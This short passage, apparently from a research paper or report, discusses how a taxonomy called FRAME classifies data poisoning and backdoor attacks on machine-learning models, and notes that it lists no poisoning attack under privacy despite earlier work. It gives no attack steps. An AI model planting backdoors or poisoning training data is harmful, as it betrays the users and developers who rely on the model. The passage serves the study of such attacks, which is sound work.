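FRAME classifies poisoning that ruins a model's output in general as an attack on availability, and targeted poisoning and backdoors as attacks on integrity. It lists no poisoning attack under privacy, although *Truth Serum* had shown in 2022 that poisoning can expose other people's records. The bank could add a link from poisoning to privacy, but it would also have to find the success rates.
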